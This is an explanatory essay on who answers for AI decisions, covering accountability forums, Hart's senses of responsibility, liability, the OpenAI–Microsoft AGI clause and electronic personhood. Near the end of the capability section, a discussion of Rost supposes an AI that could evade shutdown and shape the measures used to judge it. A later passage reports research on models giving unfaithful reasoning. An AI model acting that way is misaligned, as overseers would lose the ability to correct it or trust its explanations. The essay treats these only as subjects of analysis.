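# Who is accountable for decisions made by advanced AI systems

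## Accountability, responsibility and legitimacy: the basic ideas

Accountability for AI decisions spans law, moral philosophy and public administration. It concerns decisions that software makes, or helps people make, about someone's money, health, liberty or life, and the duties of people and organisations when such a decision goes wrong. The key terms have no settled meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone, which found 113 different conceptions of accountability.

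An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A hospital uses an AI system to order its waiting list for heart surgery. Every night the system uses patients' records to rank them by urgency, and every morning a coordinator approves the new list. One night the system moves a patient from fourth place to nineteenth, and three weeks later she dies at home, still waiting. If she had stayed in fourth place, she would have had her operation in time. The hospital had changed laboratories in the spring. The new laboratory sent its results in a different format, and the system treated an alarming blood test as missing. The manual warned customers to retest the system after any such change, but nobody at the hospital did.

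People who hear this story will ask who is responsible, which can mean any of five things: who caused the death, who is to blame for it, who has to explain it and to whom, who must pay the family, and who had the right to decide that a machine should order the list. These may be different people. The laboratory helped to cause the death but did nothing wrong. The hospital's director may have to explain it to an inspector without ever having heard of the file format. An insurer may pay the family. The hospital's board may have had the right to buy the system and still have bought it carelessly.

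Cases like this one often involve four roles. The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model or builds the system around it, here a software company. The deployer is whoever uses the system for its own purposes, here the hospital. The operator works with the system from day to day, as the coordinator does, and the affected person is the patient, who may not have known that software ranked her. More organisations are involved if the software company built on another company's model, and fewer if the hospital trained its own. They also know different things. The developer knew how the system treats a missing value and the hospital knew that its laboratory had changed, but nobody connected the two facts.

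### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a professional board, can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

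Bovens divides the process into three stages: information, debate and judgement. Suppose the forum is a national health inspectorate. The hospital hands over the system's logs, the contract and the record of approvals, and explains why it relied on the rankings. The inspectors then question whether the information is adequate and the conduct defensible, and ask why nobody repeated the tests. Finally, they reach a judgement, and the hospital may face a fine, an order to switch the system off, or bad publicity.

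Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Bovens uses the word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Drawing on research into public services, Cranefield and Oren say a forum might seek correction of the error, punishment, compensation, and changes that prevent it from happening again. Correction comes too late for the patient who died, but the other patients on the list have a strong interest in it.

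Under this definition, transparency and control do not amount to accountability. Publishing the ranking formula on the hospital's website is transparency. It helps a forum do its work, but no one in particular has to read the formula or can demand a reply. Orders that the hospital gives the developer in advance are control. Accountability concerns past conduct, though an actor who expects questions later will often behave better now. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also sets aside the looser sense, in which calling an organisation "accountable" just praises it for behaving well. The narrow sense is more useful in that one can check whether it applies.

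A public hospital answers to several forums at once, which Bovens classifies as political, legal, administrative, professional and social. The health minister answers to parliament for the hospital, a court hears the family's claim, the inspectorate audits, a disciplinary tribunal examines individual doctors, and a patients' association asks for a meeting. Each applies its own standards, and they can reach different verdicts on the same conduct. With AI, the forum may also have the wrong actor in front of it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel officer who truthfully explains why she relied on software to rank job applicants, but who does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. No reasonable questioner should be satisfied with her answer. Loi and Spielkamp argue that if the public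 can demand reasons from such an official but not from the developer whose choices shaped the result, it has answerability in form only.

### Hart's four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is a more ambiguous word than "accountable". In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of it with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Boxer reprints and examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job (role responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible (causal responsibility). The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity responsibility). The courts held him responsible for the deaths, and Hart adds that he is morally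 responsible for them too (liability responsibility).

Causal responsibility means only that something helped to bring about an outcome. A storm can be causally responsible, and so can the AI system, the laboratory's file format and the coordinator's approval. The system was therefore responsible for the patient's death in this sense, but very little follows from that about blame. Hart noticed that English often uses tense to distinguish causing an outcome from being to blame for it. If we say that a living person *was* responsible for a death, we call her a cause of it, but if we say that she *is* responsible, we blame her for it.

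Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. Hart guessed that the word "responsibility" fits fairly complex duties that need attention over a long period, but not a soldier's duty to pick up one piece of litter on command. In this sense, keeping the waiting list safe is the hospital's responsibility. It is also the coordinator's if she has to compare each change of rank with the patient's record, but if she only clicks to release the list, her duty is more like the soldier's.

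Someone has liability responsibility when they may properly be punished, blamed or required to pay. This is the sense in which the courts and the moralists held the captain responsible. Liability responsibility can be legal or moral, and one can exist without the other. For example, the hospital may owe the family money even if no individual there deserves blame.

Capacity responsibility depends on what someone is able to do. Boxer summarises the relevant capacities as appreciating moral and other reasons and acting on them. The coordinator and the developer's engineers have these capacities, though a delirious patient may not. Proposals to hold AI systems themselves responsible raise the question of whether any such system has them.

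Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, objected that Hart made too much of blame. On Gardner's view, responsibility is basically the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, and even someone who offers a bad excuse is exercising it. The coordinator can say that she trusted the list because it had been right for two years. The log entry recording a missing value also explains the ranking, but it gives a cause rather than a justification or an excuse. Gardner's view brings moral responsibility close to the obligation with which Bovens begins, and it suggests why a forum that receives only technical logs may feel that nobody has answered it.

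### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists a control condition and an epistemic, or knowledge, condition for moral responsibility, in the sense of being a fitting target of blame or praise. Philosophers usually treat each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

On one standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person has control if she could have done otherwise. The coordinator could have, in the sense that her screen has a button for changing the order, but if she gets four minutes for 140 names, it is less clear how much control that gives her. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose the range of options in front of them. Thompson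 would not excuse them for that reason, but would ask which alternatives were realistically available and adjust the blame accordingly. Some of the blame may then belong to whoever set the four-minute limit.

The knowledge condition has several parts. In an example from the Stanford entry, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John must be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, its likely consequences and, some philosophers add, an alternative. If he mistakes the button for a light switch, he has an excuse. Most philosophers think he loses that excuse if his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread when he took the job. The hospital manager who never opened the manual is in much the same position.

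Philosophers also disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have foreseen the specific kind of event that occurred, while others think it is enough that he foresaw someone might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because any hospital that buys a ranking system can foresee that it will one day rank a patient wrongly, but hardly any could foresee an error involving this blood test in this format.

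### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The coordinator, the manager, the board and the developer's engineers each contributed only a little to the death. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): when many people contribute in different ways to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The problem long predates AI. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates it with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers had left weaknesses in the ship. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to work out who was to blame for what, and how much.

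Bovens lists four ways in which forums deal with this. They can treat the organisation as a single actor and fine the hospital; let the director take the blame; hold any member answerable for the whole, which is rarely fair; or judge each person by their own contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do. For the last approach, Thompson advises describing the outcome narrowly. For example, somebody was in charge of testing the system after the change of laboratory, even though no individual stands out as the cause of a death on a waiting list. Thompson concedes that the harm a large organisation does often still exceeds the sum of its members' identifiable faults. Thompson therefore proposes appointing, in advance, independent and knowledgeable overseers to find and correct flaws in the organisation's design.

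A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which there are culprits but they are hard to identify. The hospital story would involve a gap if the hospital had repeated the tests and the coordinator had checked the records, and everyone else had also done their work well, but the system had learned from past cases to rank a rare combination of symptoms as harmless, in a way that no one could have anticipated. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps occur.

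### Who pays

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The law can impose it without settling questions of accountability, responsibility or legitimacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes the forms liability takes in the United States.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The family would have to prove that the hospital owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the hospital could reasonably have anticipated.

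Strict liability holds defendants responsible for harm regardless of how careful they were. Its best-known form makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products, partly because a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injured. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes a second form, which covers unusual activities that remain highly dangerous even when people carry them out with reasonable care.

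Vicarious liability makes one party pay for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf. If the coordinator was negligent in the course of her work, the hospital may have to pay for the resulting harm.

Under joint and several liability, each of the liable defendants owes the entire sum, whatever its share of the fault, according to Nolo, a publisher of legal guides. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the family can collect everything from the hospital.

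Negligence corresponds fairly closely to blame, since both depend on what a person could have foreseen and done. Strict and vicarious liability do not, so a court can order compensation even where a philosopher would find a responsibility gap. The family would be compensated but might still feel that nobody had answered for the death.

### The right to decide

Legitimacy is the standing that gives people subject to a decision reason to accept it as binding, even when they dislike it. It is easily confused with a decision's other merits.

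If a trial shows that a system predicts deaths on a waiting list better than surgeons do, its accuracy is a good reason to use it. But a prediction cannot settle whether the sickest patient should go first, or the one with the most years to gain, or the one who has waited longest. Somebody has to choose, which raises the question of who has the right to. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company that supplies a government with software for making important decisions about citizens. Its chief executive has built in principles that are ethically and economically sounder than the ones the government asked for, and the community is better off as a result. If self-government requires that rulers answer to citizens, the citizens still have a complaint, because they never chose the executive and cannot vote her out.

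Legality is also different from legitimacy. An old procurement statute might allow the hospital to let its supplier choose the principle, even though no legislator ever considered that possibility. Patients could still reasonably say that a lawful purchase is a poor basis for deciding who waits. A decision that everybody has good reason to respect can also be unlawful because of a missing signature.

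Public acceptance is not enough either. Patients may accept the list because they trust the hospital or do not know that software draws it up. A survey would measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept the decision, and people can accept an illegitimate decision or reject a legitimate one. Consulting patients beforehand may well make the system more legitimate, but for Bovens it would not make the hospital accountable, because nobody has yet had to justify anything.

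### Which question each case tests

The first case, a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, concerns the right to decide. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The question is whether a measure of machine intelligence can determine who should decide or answer for anything. The case of Albania's virtual minister also concerns the right to decide, but in public office. It raises the question of where a government decision gets its authority if software makes it.

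Proposals to hold AI systems themselves responsible concern blame, and they depend on whether a machine can have the capacities Hart had in mind. With driverless cars, the question is how much control the person behind the wheel still has. With the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, it is how much a person's approval of a target is worth when they lack the time or knowledge to assess it. The case of OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involves harm that nobody intended, so there may be a responsibility gap.

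Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts, raises the question of who must explain decisions and what people can do when no one gives them reasons. The oversight bodies for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, raise the other half of the accountability relationship, which is the forum such a company should answer to. Court cases on chatbots, hiring software and search summaries concern who must pay, as do two American bills and a European directive, whose drafters had to choose among forms of liability.

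## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, made rights and payments depend on the arrival of AGI. Under the original version, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI, so the companies had to agree on what AGI meant and who could announce it. They revised their answers several times and stopped trying to answer these questions in April 2026.

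### The charter and the 2019 contract

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, published a charter in April 2018 that described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the idea through the company's later announcements. The definition was good enough for a statement of purpose in 2018, when no money depended on it, but it is much less useful as a test. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wage bill, and it is unclear whether a system outperforms a person if it does a job better but costs more.

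In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, and Sam Altman, its chief executive. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract repeated the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board had the power to decide that AGI had arrived and could then cut off Microsoft's access.

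VentureBeat asked lawyers about this arrangement in 2023. The nonprofit's board then had six members, none from Microsoft: Altman, two other OpenAI executives and three outsiders. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual for a board to decide something so operational but saw no legal obstacle. He thought it might lead to a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the mission of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

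OpenAI said that Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". The rest of humanity was a beneficiary of this arrangement but not a forum in Bovens's sense, and nobody had given it a way to question the board. Someone who thought the board had decided wrongly could try suing. Musk did so in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), his complaint alleged that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was already AGI, and that OpenAI had given it to Microsoft instead of sharing it with the world. OpenAI called the suit frivolous.

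### The profit threshold and the expert panel

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under an agreement the companies made the year before, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the sum as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have had to both outperform people at most valuable work and be able to earn the money. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. The threshold protected Microsoft's investment, since the board could hardly cut Microsoft off before OpenAI was able to pay it in full. It had little to do with intelligence, because a system that outperformed every living scientist might have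 failed the test if OpenAI had decided to sell it at cost.

Microsoft still wanted the clause removed. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because of the clause.

Under the settlement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI would declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), once the panel had done so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would also last only until AGI. But Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products until 2032, even for models that came after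 AGI, which removed the worst risk it had faced under the 2019 contract.

The panel had some features of a forum, since OpenAI would have had to justify a claim of AGI to people who could reject it. But on the published terms, the panel could only refuse to confirm a declaration, not make one itself, so OpenAI could have delayed a declaration indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had published no criteria and named no members. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed awarding oneself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the two men had no shared definition or timeline when they discussed the panel in a joint podcast.

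Contracts that depend on uncertain events usually have firmer triggers than AGI. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives two examples. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes, have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. In biotech mergers, a later payment often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a drug by a certain date. (Statutes on frontier AI use training compute and company revenue, which are also easier to check than intelligence.) The drug example is more instructive because approval, like AGI, is not a physical measurement. It works as a trigger because an agency that neither company controls already decides on approval, under rules that both can read. The AGI panel might have been independent, but it had no such rules.

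On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft confirming that the terms between the two companies still applied. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but did not repeat the definition. The process still required OpenAI to declare AGI and the panel to verify the declaration.

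This lasted two months. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April do not mention AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, and its licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead. Going by the published terms, nobody now has the power to declare AGI, and a declaration would not change either company's rights or obligations.

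OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated an end to Microsoft's exclusive licence, one of the things AGI was supposed to end, without anyone verifying anything about a model. Control of OpenAI did not depend on a finding of AGI either. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that builds the models and can replace them at any time, while Microsoft owns roughly 27%. OpenAI adopted that structure after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose questions about it did not require a definition of AGI.

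### Two technical definitions

Researchers have proposed testable definitions of AGI. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. According to Todd's summary in *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent" AGI matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile, and superintelligence beats everyone. In a 2025 update, Morris and colleagues still rated the systems of the day as "emerging", which is below "competent".

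"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from a tool under a person's full control, through consultant and collaborator, to an agent that works by itself. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose the level and may sensibly keep a very capable system in a consultant's role. A capability grade therefore does not show how much a system does by itself or who allowed it to.

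The second definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Systems are scored on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, and a score of 100% would be AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The tests are human ones adapted to machines, and some questions are very simple, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

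| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

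By this measure, the model that Musk had called AGI scored 27%. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two models in the table, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, rates newer ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162.5. Index points cannot be converted into percentages of AGI, but they show that the models in the table are well behind newer ones.

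GPT-5's total also depends on how the ten ability scores are averaged. An ordinary average lets its full marks in mathematics make up for its zero in memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that a severe deficit in one ability usually disables a person, and it compares averages that penalise such gaps to different degrees. The general form is ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p), where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores as fractions of full marks and a lower p penalises gaps more. GPT-5 scores 57% with p = 1, which is the ordinary average, and about 49% with p = ½. As p approaches zero, its score falls to zero because of its zero in memory storage.

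*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out other choices that the psychological theory does not settle, including how to adapt the human tests and how to weight each ability. It is also unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. If the October 2025 panel had adopted this test, the choice of average alone could have changed the date on which OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft.

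Even a perfect score would not have met the contract's definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they measure human-level cognition, not economic value. OpenAI's definition, as Todd reads it, requires that people would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

### Why a score does not identify who must answer

A capability score measures what a model can do under test conditions. GPT-5's score of 57% is the same whether a hospital, a ministry or nobody is using the model. Holding someone accountable requires knowing who authorised the system's use, who controlled it, and who owes whom an explanation. These facts can change from one use to the next without changing the score, so they cannot be inferred from it. The only exception would be if a sufficiently capable system became the responsible party itself, which is a separate question that test results alone cannot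 settle.

Suppose a model makes the same mistake in three places. A specialist's letter describes a kidney disease that is in remission and likely to return, and the model summarises it as cured.

The first place is a clinic, where a doctor uses the model to summarise her post. She stops a patient's medication after reading only the summary of a letter, though the full letter is on her screen. She owes the patient an explanation and may owe one to her professional board. The clinic authorised the tool and may have to explain what it told its doctors about errors.

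A benefits office receives the same letter with a disability claim. The model classes the claimant as fit for work, and the office's software sends a refusal that no official has read. There is no doctor to question. The agency decided to let the summary settle the claim, so it must give the claimant reasons, a tribunal can overturn the refusal, and a minister may have to defend the scheme in parliament.

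Researchers in the developer's laboratory wrote the letter themselves, about an invented patient, to measure how often the model makes this kind of error. Nobody has lost medicine or income, and the researchers owe their colleagues an accurate report of the result. If the company then sells the model to benefits offices, that report becomes evidence of what the company knew.

One can also keep the use fixed and change the model. If the benefits office switches to a model that scores 95%, it will probably make fewer mistakes, but it must still give reasons for each refusal. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2020, Microsoft's licence would have been at risk, but a claimant wrongly refused a benefit would still have gone to the same tribunal.

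In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Judges had to receive warnings about the program's limits, and its estimate could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost connects the ruling with what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best is entitled to command. The case is a rather easy test of the principle that knowing best does not confer authority, because later research found COMPAS no better at prediction than untrained volunteers, so the court did not have to withhold authority from something that knew better.

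### How capability affects accountability

A system's capability affects what people can foresee, and both blame and negligence depend on that. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A benefits office that knew this and still relied on the model to remember from one week to the next that a claimant's file contained an error could hardly call the resulting refusal unforeseeable. A developer's own tests limit its excuses in the same way. When a system is much better than its users at a task, it may act in ways they could not have anticipated, which gives them a better excuse. The excuse is still incomplete, because they could have foreseen that they would be unable to predict what the system would do.

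A more capable model can also weaken human control, even if no one changes the rules. The doctor can overrule a bad summary because she can read the letter. If the model's advice rested on a pattern across ten million patient records, she could accept or ignore it but could not check it, even though the decision would still formally be hers.

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that the people who govern and the people who judge them have minds of roughly the same kind and power. In Rost's account, transparency, answerability and sanctions all fail when that assumption does.

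The comparison is with central banks. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, and they have deliberately given up day-to-day control because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Yet central banks remain accountable because they publish minutes and hold press conferences, their governors must testify before the legislature, and politicians can replace their leaders through appointments. Legislators can also check, with help from staff economists, whether inflation is on target. The three checks work separately, so a bank that explains itself badly in its minutes still has to testify, and its governor can still lose the job.

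Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with constitutionally limited authority over an area such as treaty compliance. People can override it and must periodically renew its mandate, which it tries to carry out. The overseers can see outcomes, but they lack the tools to work out whether the system caused them. The system can testify, but they may be unable to follow the testimony. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better research tools might cure, from incomprehensibility, which would remain even if overseers could inspect every step of the reasoning. The overseers can threaten to switch the system off, but it may be able to get around the threat, and there is no governor to replace. All three checks now depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance independently, and fail without it.

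Overseers could arguably judge an AI system by its track record alone, much as a patient can trust a surgeon without understanding surgery. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, but doubts it would work if the gap between the system and its overseers were very large, because the system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it.

Part of the argument is true by definition. Rost calls an asymmetry "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so radical asymmetry necessarily undermines those checks. Whether a given system has reached that point with a given overseer is an empirical question that neither a percentage of AGI nor an index score will settle, and the answer may differ between tasks for the same model. A tribunal can compare a benefit refusal with the statute and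 the specialist's letter, regardless of how the model reached it. Advice is much harder to judge when its effects take ten years to appear and have many other causes.

Rost's imagined system also holds the office, whereas in the benefits office an agency made up of people holds it. A tribunal can ask the agency why it refuses money for reasons it cannot state, and can find the answer inadequate without understanding the model. The minister can still lose her post. This protection weakens if the tribunal can no longer recognise a wrong decision. Rost cites Paul Tucker's principle that a legislature should delegate power to independent agencies only with clear and limited mandates. With AI, the legislature would have to set those limits before handing over power, while it can still judge the system's work without asking the system.

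## Proposals to hold the AI system itself responsible

Blame and liability for an AI system's decisions usually fall on a person or an organisation. Some philosophers, lawyers and politicians have suggested that they could sometimes fall on the system itself. The best-known suggestion is in the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

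### Electronic persons

The Parliament feared that the law contained a responsibility gap. Existing rules covered harm by a robot if the robot was defective or if somebody could have foreseen and avoided what it did. A robot that learned from its own experience might hurt someone when neither condition applied, and the victim would then have nobody to sue.

Electronic personhood was the last of six options that the Parliament wanted the Commission to study, and was meant for "the long run". The others included compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and a public register where anyone dealing with a robot could look up the limits on its fund's payouts. For the time being, the resolution placed responsibility on people, with the trainer's responsibility increasing the longer the robot was trained. The Parliament's definition of a smart robot required some kind of physical body, so an AI agent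 that exists only as software would not have qualified.

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the European Commission against legal personhood for robots, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories, and UP' Magazine put the number at 220. The signatories thought the European Parliament had overestimated robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint of "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity. The company model did not fit either, because a company always has people behind it who represent and direct it.

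The European Commission left electronic personhood out of the AI strategy it published in April 2018. In 2019 a group of liability experts advised the Commission that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons and organisations could nearly always bear the liability. The European Parliament took the same view in a resolution of October 2020.

### Can an AI system deserve blame?

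The Parliament was concerned with compensation rather than blame. Blame requires what Hart called capacity responsibility, which philosophers usually take to mean the ability to act for reasons, understand moral demands, and be a suitable target of blame or sanctions.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require much less of a moral agent. They define an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. If its actions can cause moral good or evil, it is a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which we can recognise as the source of a good action without supposing that the dog knows it is good. They call such agents "accountable" but not "responsible", and would respond to a bad one by modifying,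 disconnecting or deleting it. Accountability in this sense is closer to Hart's causal responsibility than to blame, and it does not involve answering to a forum, which a dog cannot do. The hospital's ranking system might well count as a moral agent on this view, but the patient's family still would not know who had wronged her.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (Christian List, 2021) compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups. A company can pursue goals that none of its employees has, and List thinks it can be responsible for what it does, provided that it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about what it ought to do, and has enough control to act on them. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the same conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built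 them to function as moral agents or somebody else has agreed to take on the liability.

The hospital's system fails the second condition because it cannot evaluate whether the sickest patient should go first. A current language model can discuss that question at length, and the main disagreement is over whether this amounts to understanding. Carissa Véliz, in *Moral Zombies* (2021), argues that it does not, because something that has never felt pain cannot grasp why causing pain matters. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, objects to judging qualities such as understanding by behaviour alone. He argues that trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and an ability to understand norms, and he treats who is accountable for the agent as a further, institutional question.

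Some evidence also weighs against taking a model's reasons at face value. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models often switched to A, then justified the choice with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. People also rationalise, but if being responsible means being able to offer a justification or an excuse, as Gardner holds, it matters whether the justification is connected to what produced the act.

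Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense unless it can suffer. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. List could reply that companies do not suffer either, yet we blame them. This reply is only partly convincing, because a company has employees and shareholders who can feel ashamed or lose their savings, while an AI system has no members.

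Even if List is right about some future system, its makers would be no less blameworthy, because moral responsibility is not a fixed quantity that the parties have to divide. For example, if someone hires a thief to steal something, both are fully to blame for the theft.

### How far people blame machines

People blame machines to some extent, whatever philosophers conclude. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. Robovie, a robot the researchers secretly controlled, then wrongly told each student that they had not found enough items to win. About 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person but more than a vending machine.

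Gabriel Lima and colleagues found a similar pattern with software in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems and people to similar degrees for the same decision, and wanted both to justify themselves. Participants were less willing to assign AI systems forward-looking responsibilities, such as duties.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2021) surveyed 3,559 people about electronic personhood. Respondents wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, though they did not attribute mental states to them. They did not expect the punishment to achieve deterrence or retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents own the assets they would need to pay a fine.

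These answers suggest a practical danger that people may accept "the AI did it" as an excuse from a company. But they cannot show that a machine deserves blame, just as the captain in Hart's story could not make the storms guilty by blaming them.

### Legal persons without minds

*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) defines legal personhood as the capacity to bear rights and duties within a legal system. A company has this capacity because the law grants it, not because the company has a mind. It can own a warehouse, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit. It acts through its directors and employees, and courts treat what they do and know in the course of their work as the company's own acts and knowledge.

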